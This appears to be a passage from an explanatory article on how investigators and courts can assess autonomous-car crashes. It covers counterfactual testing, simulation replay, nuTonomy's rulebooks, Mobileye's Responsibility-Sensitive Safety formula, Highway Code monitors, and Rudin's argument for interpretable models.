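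An investigator with access to the training code could have recognised the crash-seeking car without a solver, because the 500 points were written in the code. The tool would be more useful for a fault that nobody intended. In another test, a program predicted people's health risk using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The program was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a body mass index of about 36, but the program would have calculated 0.05. The decision tree was correct, so an explanation of the tree alone would have missed the mistake. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a comparable problem outside its networks, in the rule that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

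Judson and colleagues claim only that an investigator can judge a car's purpose from its conduct, as courts do with human drivers, not that the car has intentions as people do. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". What-if questions can also help divide blame between machines. In another example, a junction's warning system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and alerts a car, which hits her. Much of the blame moves to the junction if the car would have braked harder for a pedestrian warning, but it stays with the car if no warning would have made any difference.

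The proofs have limits even for a simple program. Because the tool keeps the rest of the world fixed after the critical moment, it can prove that the car would have waited, but not that waiting would have prevented the crash. The proofs also work only if the log is accurate, the code examined is the code that was in the car, and the program always does the same thing in the same situation. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends the analysis to systems that act under uncertainty by measuring how much influence a system had over an outcome and how far its behaviour fits an intention to bring that outcome about.

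### From small programs to camera networks

Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work, since symbolic execution analyzes a program path by path and a network can have too many paths. A unit that replaces negative values with zero works like an "if" statement, so each one can double the number of paths. Driving networks have far more than 300 such units, but even 300 could produce 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

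Specialised solvers avoid following each path separately, but exact checking is still hard. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for making cars follow traffic law, notes that exact checking of systems that combine networks with logic is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the system. A faster method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take if every pixel varied slightly. If the braking score stays above the threshold across its whole range, the car would have braked for all those variations. But the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the result is often inconclusive.

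Even with unlimited computing power, an investigator couldn't ask the same what-if question about a camera network. At the simulated junction, "the other car is signalling right" was a single log entry that the investigator could change. A camera network has no such entry, so somebody would have to define, in terms of pixels, every possible image of that junction in which the signal is off. Nobody knows how to write that formula. The tool would also have to rely on the car's record of the signal. If the lamp had never been on, every answer about the decision program would still be correct. The fault would lie in the part of the car that misread the signal, which the investigator couldn't test with what-if questions.

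### Replaying the crash

Simulation avoids both difficulties because it runs the whole system. The company loads the stored sensor data and the exact software version, and checks that the simulated car makes the original stop. The engineer then edits the scene and runs the simulation again. This works for a network of any size, and because it includes perception, it can test whether the shadow under the plastic sheet caused the braking.

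The engineer gives up proof. Suppose she replaces the sheet with 60 different stretches of bare road, and the car drives on every time. If the car really drove on only 95 per cent of the time, the chance of it doing so in all 60 scenes would be less than 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So she can be fairly confident that the true rate is higher, as long as her 60 scenes are a fair sample, which the cyclist's lawyer would have more reason to question than the arithmetic. This level of confidence should be more than enough for a civil court.

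The recording also soon stops being accurate. After half a second, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared is 1 metre behind where it would have been at constant speed, and after a full second it is 4 metres behind. The simulator then has to generate new images to replace the recorded ones and predict what everyone else would have done. The engineer can test the initial decision to brake using mostly real data, but to show that gentler braking would have saved the cyclist's wrist, she needs a model of how the cyclist would have behaved.

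Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the driving software safe. A simulator that correctly predicts one version's accident rate may wrongly predict the next version's, because the new version may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion. This is a serious objection to approving new software based on simulated miles. It matters less after a crash, when the engineer has one scene, one version of the software and a real event to compare with the replay. But the court wants to know about a scene that didn't happen, so she has no real event to compare with that simulation.

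### Putting traffic law into a form computers can check

What-if tests can show why a car braked, but a court also needs a standard for judging the braking. Several groups have tried to write driving standards precisely enough for a computer to apply.

One difficulty is that drivers sometimes have to break a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, dealt with this. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a formula that measures how badly a possible course of events would break it. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds spent above it. For harm to people, it could be the energy that a collision would transfer to their bodies. The company ranks the rules, and the software compares its options on the most important rule first. It considers a lower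 rule only if the options tie on everything above it. (A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, which gives engineers freedom where the order doesn't matter.)

Here is an invented rulebook for the plastic sheet, with the scores the car would calculate if it detected a child 18 metres ahead:

| Rule, most important first | Brake hard | Slow gently | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit a person (impact speed, metres per second) | 0 | 6 | 11 |
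| With someone close behind, don't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared (excess) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't delay the journey (seconds lost) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Braking hard does best in the top row, so the lower rows don't count. If the car had recognised the sheet as plastic, the top row would be all zeros. The middle row would then rule out hard braking, and the bottom row would favour driving on. Anyone can read this table and disagree with it. The cyclist's lawyer, for instance, might argue that a small chance of hitting someone ahead shouldn't always outweigh a near-certain injury behind.

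The ranking can have uncomfortable results. In a simulated test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres in front of nuTonomy's car, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being to blame.

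A company might like that rule more than the public would. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't decide such priorities, and that the important ones should be set in national or global regulation after public debate. That debate would have many rules to cover. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 in a limited area, and the researchers estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200.

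### How far back should the cyclist have been?

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, is a better-known attempt to define fault in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. They wanted to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
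- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate how much distance a following vehicle needs in the worst case that it has to allow for. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The follower takes a response time *ρ* to react, and may even speed up during that time at a rate *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The safe distance is

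*d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *vᵣ* is the follower's speed, *v_f* is the speed of the vehicle in front, and *B* is the hardest braking the follower has to allow for. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before braking, and the third gives the distance it covers while braking. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle in front.

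The formula was meant for cars, but it can also be tried on the cyclist. Suppose she was riding at 9 metres per second (20 mph), 12 metres behind a car doing 11 (25 mph). Let her response time be one second, *a* be 1 and *b* be 4 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 9 + 0.5 + 12.5 − 121/2*B*, or 22 − 60.5/*B*. These values and the choices of *B* in the table are only illustrations.

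| Hardest braking she must allow for | Safe distance | Her position at 12 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres per second squared | 9.9 metres | Far enough back |
| 8 metres per second squared | 14.4 metres | Too close |
| No limit | 22 metres | Too close |

Who was at fault depends on *B*. The cyclist was following too closely if cyclists have to expect braking at 8. If they have to expect only 5, she kept enough distance, and the car braked harder than she had to expect. Judson and colleagues reproduce this part of RSS in a short piece of code that limits how hard the vehicle in front may brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. A high *B* covers more emergencies but makes everyone leave very large gaps, and with no limit, drivers would have to treat each vehicle ahead as if it were standing still.

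Given the values, mathematicians can prove that a following car that responds as the model requires will never hit a vehicle in front that keeps to its limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of this proof for movement along the road. It also derives monitors from the proven model, which measure how closely a simulated car's behaviour matches it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the RSS rules are written as equations of motion and not in logic, so nobody can work out what follows from them. It restates the rules as obligations and permissions, such as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively.

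None of these proofs can show that the formula is a correct reading of the law. RSS is one company's interpretation of the duty of care, and a court could find that a driver who satisfied it was still careless.

### What a rule monitor can tell a judge

A judge may find a rule easier to assess if it is close to ordinary English. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) rewrites some of the junction rules in Britain's Highway Code in *Logical English*, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a program. One rule, slightly reworded, is that a vehicle potentially violates the rule on entering the junction if it has a red light and is not stopped. The paper then simulates a small road network with cars, ambulances and pedestrians. Programs called monitors, which stand in for roadside cameras or the police, record potential violations, and another program, the validator,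 checks whether the vehicle had permission. An ordinary car that passes the red light commits a punishable violation, but an ambulance has an excuse, so its violation is "mitigated".

Other researchers use *temporal logic*, which adds words like "always" and "until" to formal rules. According to Manas and colleagues, some versions also measure how far a driver was from breaking a rule. For the rule "always keep at least the safe distance", the score would be the smallest value of the actual distance minus the safe distance. If cyclists must allow for braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 14.4 metres, so the cyclist's score at 12 metres is −2.4 metres.

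Suppose the braking car had a monitor that applied the invented rulebook. Its report might read: "Braked at 8 metres per second squared with a cyclist 12 metres behind. Limit: 5 metres per second squared. Exception: child in the car's path." A judge could compare the limit and the exception with the law, and the braking and the distance with the recordings. She would see in the video that the "child" was a plastic sheet, so she would know which part of the company's justification had failed, which she could not learn from a heat map.

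She still can't learn from the monitor why the car detected a child. The monitor treats the perception system's output as fact, and Sartor and colleagues state that they assume the sensor readings are correct. When that input is wrong, a monitor can classify a clear violation as legal. If a monitor had used the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, it would have reported that the Waymo car was free to pass. An independent source of facts, such as the bus's own camera, would have exposed the error.

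Rules can also conflict, as they did when Waymo's cars drove past school buses to avoid blocking them. A rulebook that ranked "wait for the children" above "don't block the bus" would have settled that conflict, if its writers had foreseen it. Much of the Highway Code is harder to formalise because it uses phrases such as "take extra care". Someone has to decide how much care that means before writing it as a formula, and a court may already have decided differently.

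If a neural network drives the car, a monitor's report can justify a decision without explaining it. The report can show that the car complied with a rule when it braked, but the network may have braked for an unrelated reason. We can know that the rule caused the braking only if the rule is part of the software that makes the decision.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for building systems that way. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, it would be a simpler model that did the same job, and nobody would need the original. She prefers models whose own workings explain their decisions.

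Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models perform worse. Her main counterexample comes from criminal justice, where American courts have used a secret commercial formula called COMPAS to predict who will be arrested again. She and her colleagues trained a program to find short lists of rules in the same kind of data. One list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can read those rules, check her record against them, and argue that it is unfair to judge her by her age. Rudin thinks results like this are common when the data consists of meaningful facts, because many models then predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

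Planning a car's path from a list of objects is a problem of this kind, and some evidence suggests that her argument applies to it. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that a planner based on a few simple rules drove better in simulation than the learned planners they compared it with. A car with such a planner wouldn't need a second model to imitate the planner's reasons, because the log would contain the real ones. But the simulation supplied an accurate list of objects. On real streets, such a list leaves out too much, which is partly why Waymo and Tesla moved away from hand-written planning.

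Rudin's argument is weakest for perception, because a pixel means nothing on its own. Her group built a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with examples from its training data. Its explanation might be that an object is a child because one part looks like the legs of a child in a training image and another part looks like that child's coat. On photographs of birds and cars, such networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. But the network measures similarity using learned numbers, which may not match what a person sees. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that compressing a photograph, which barely changes how it looks to a person, could greatly change which examples the network treated as similar. If the braking car had a network like this, the judge might see the edge of the plastic sheet displayed next to a child's coat, but she would still have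 to ask an expert why the network treated them as similar.
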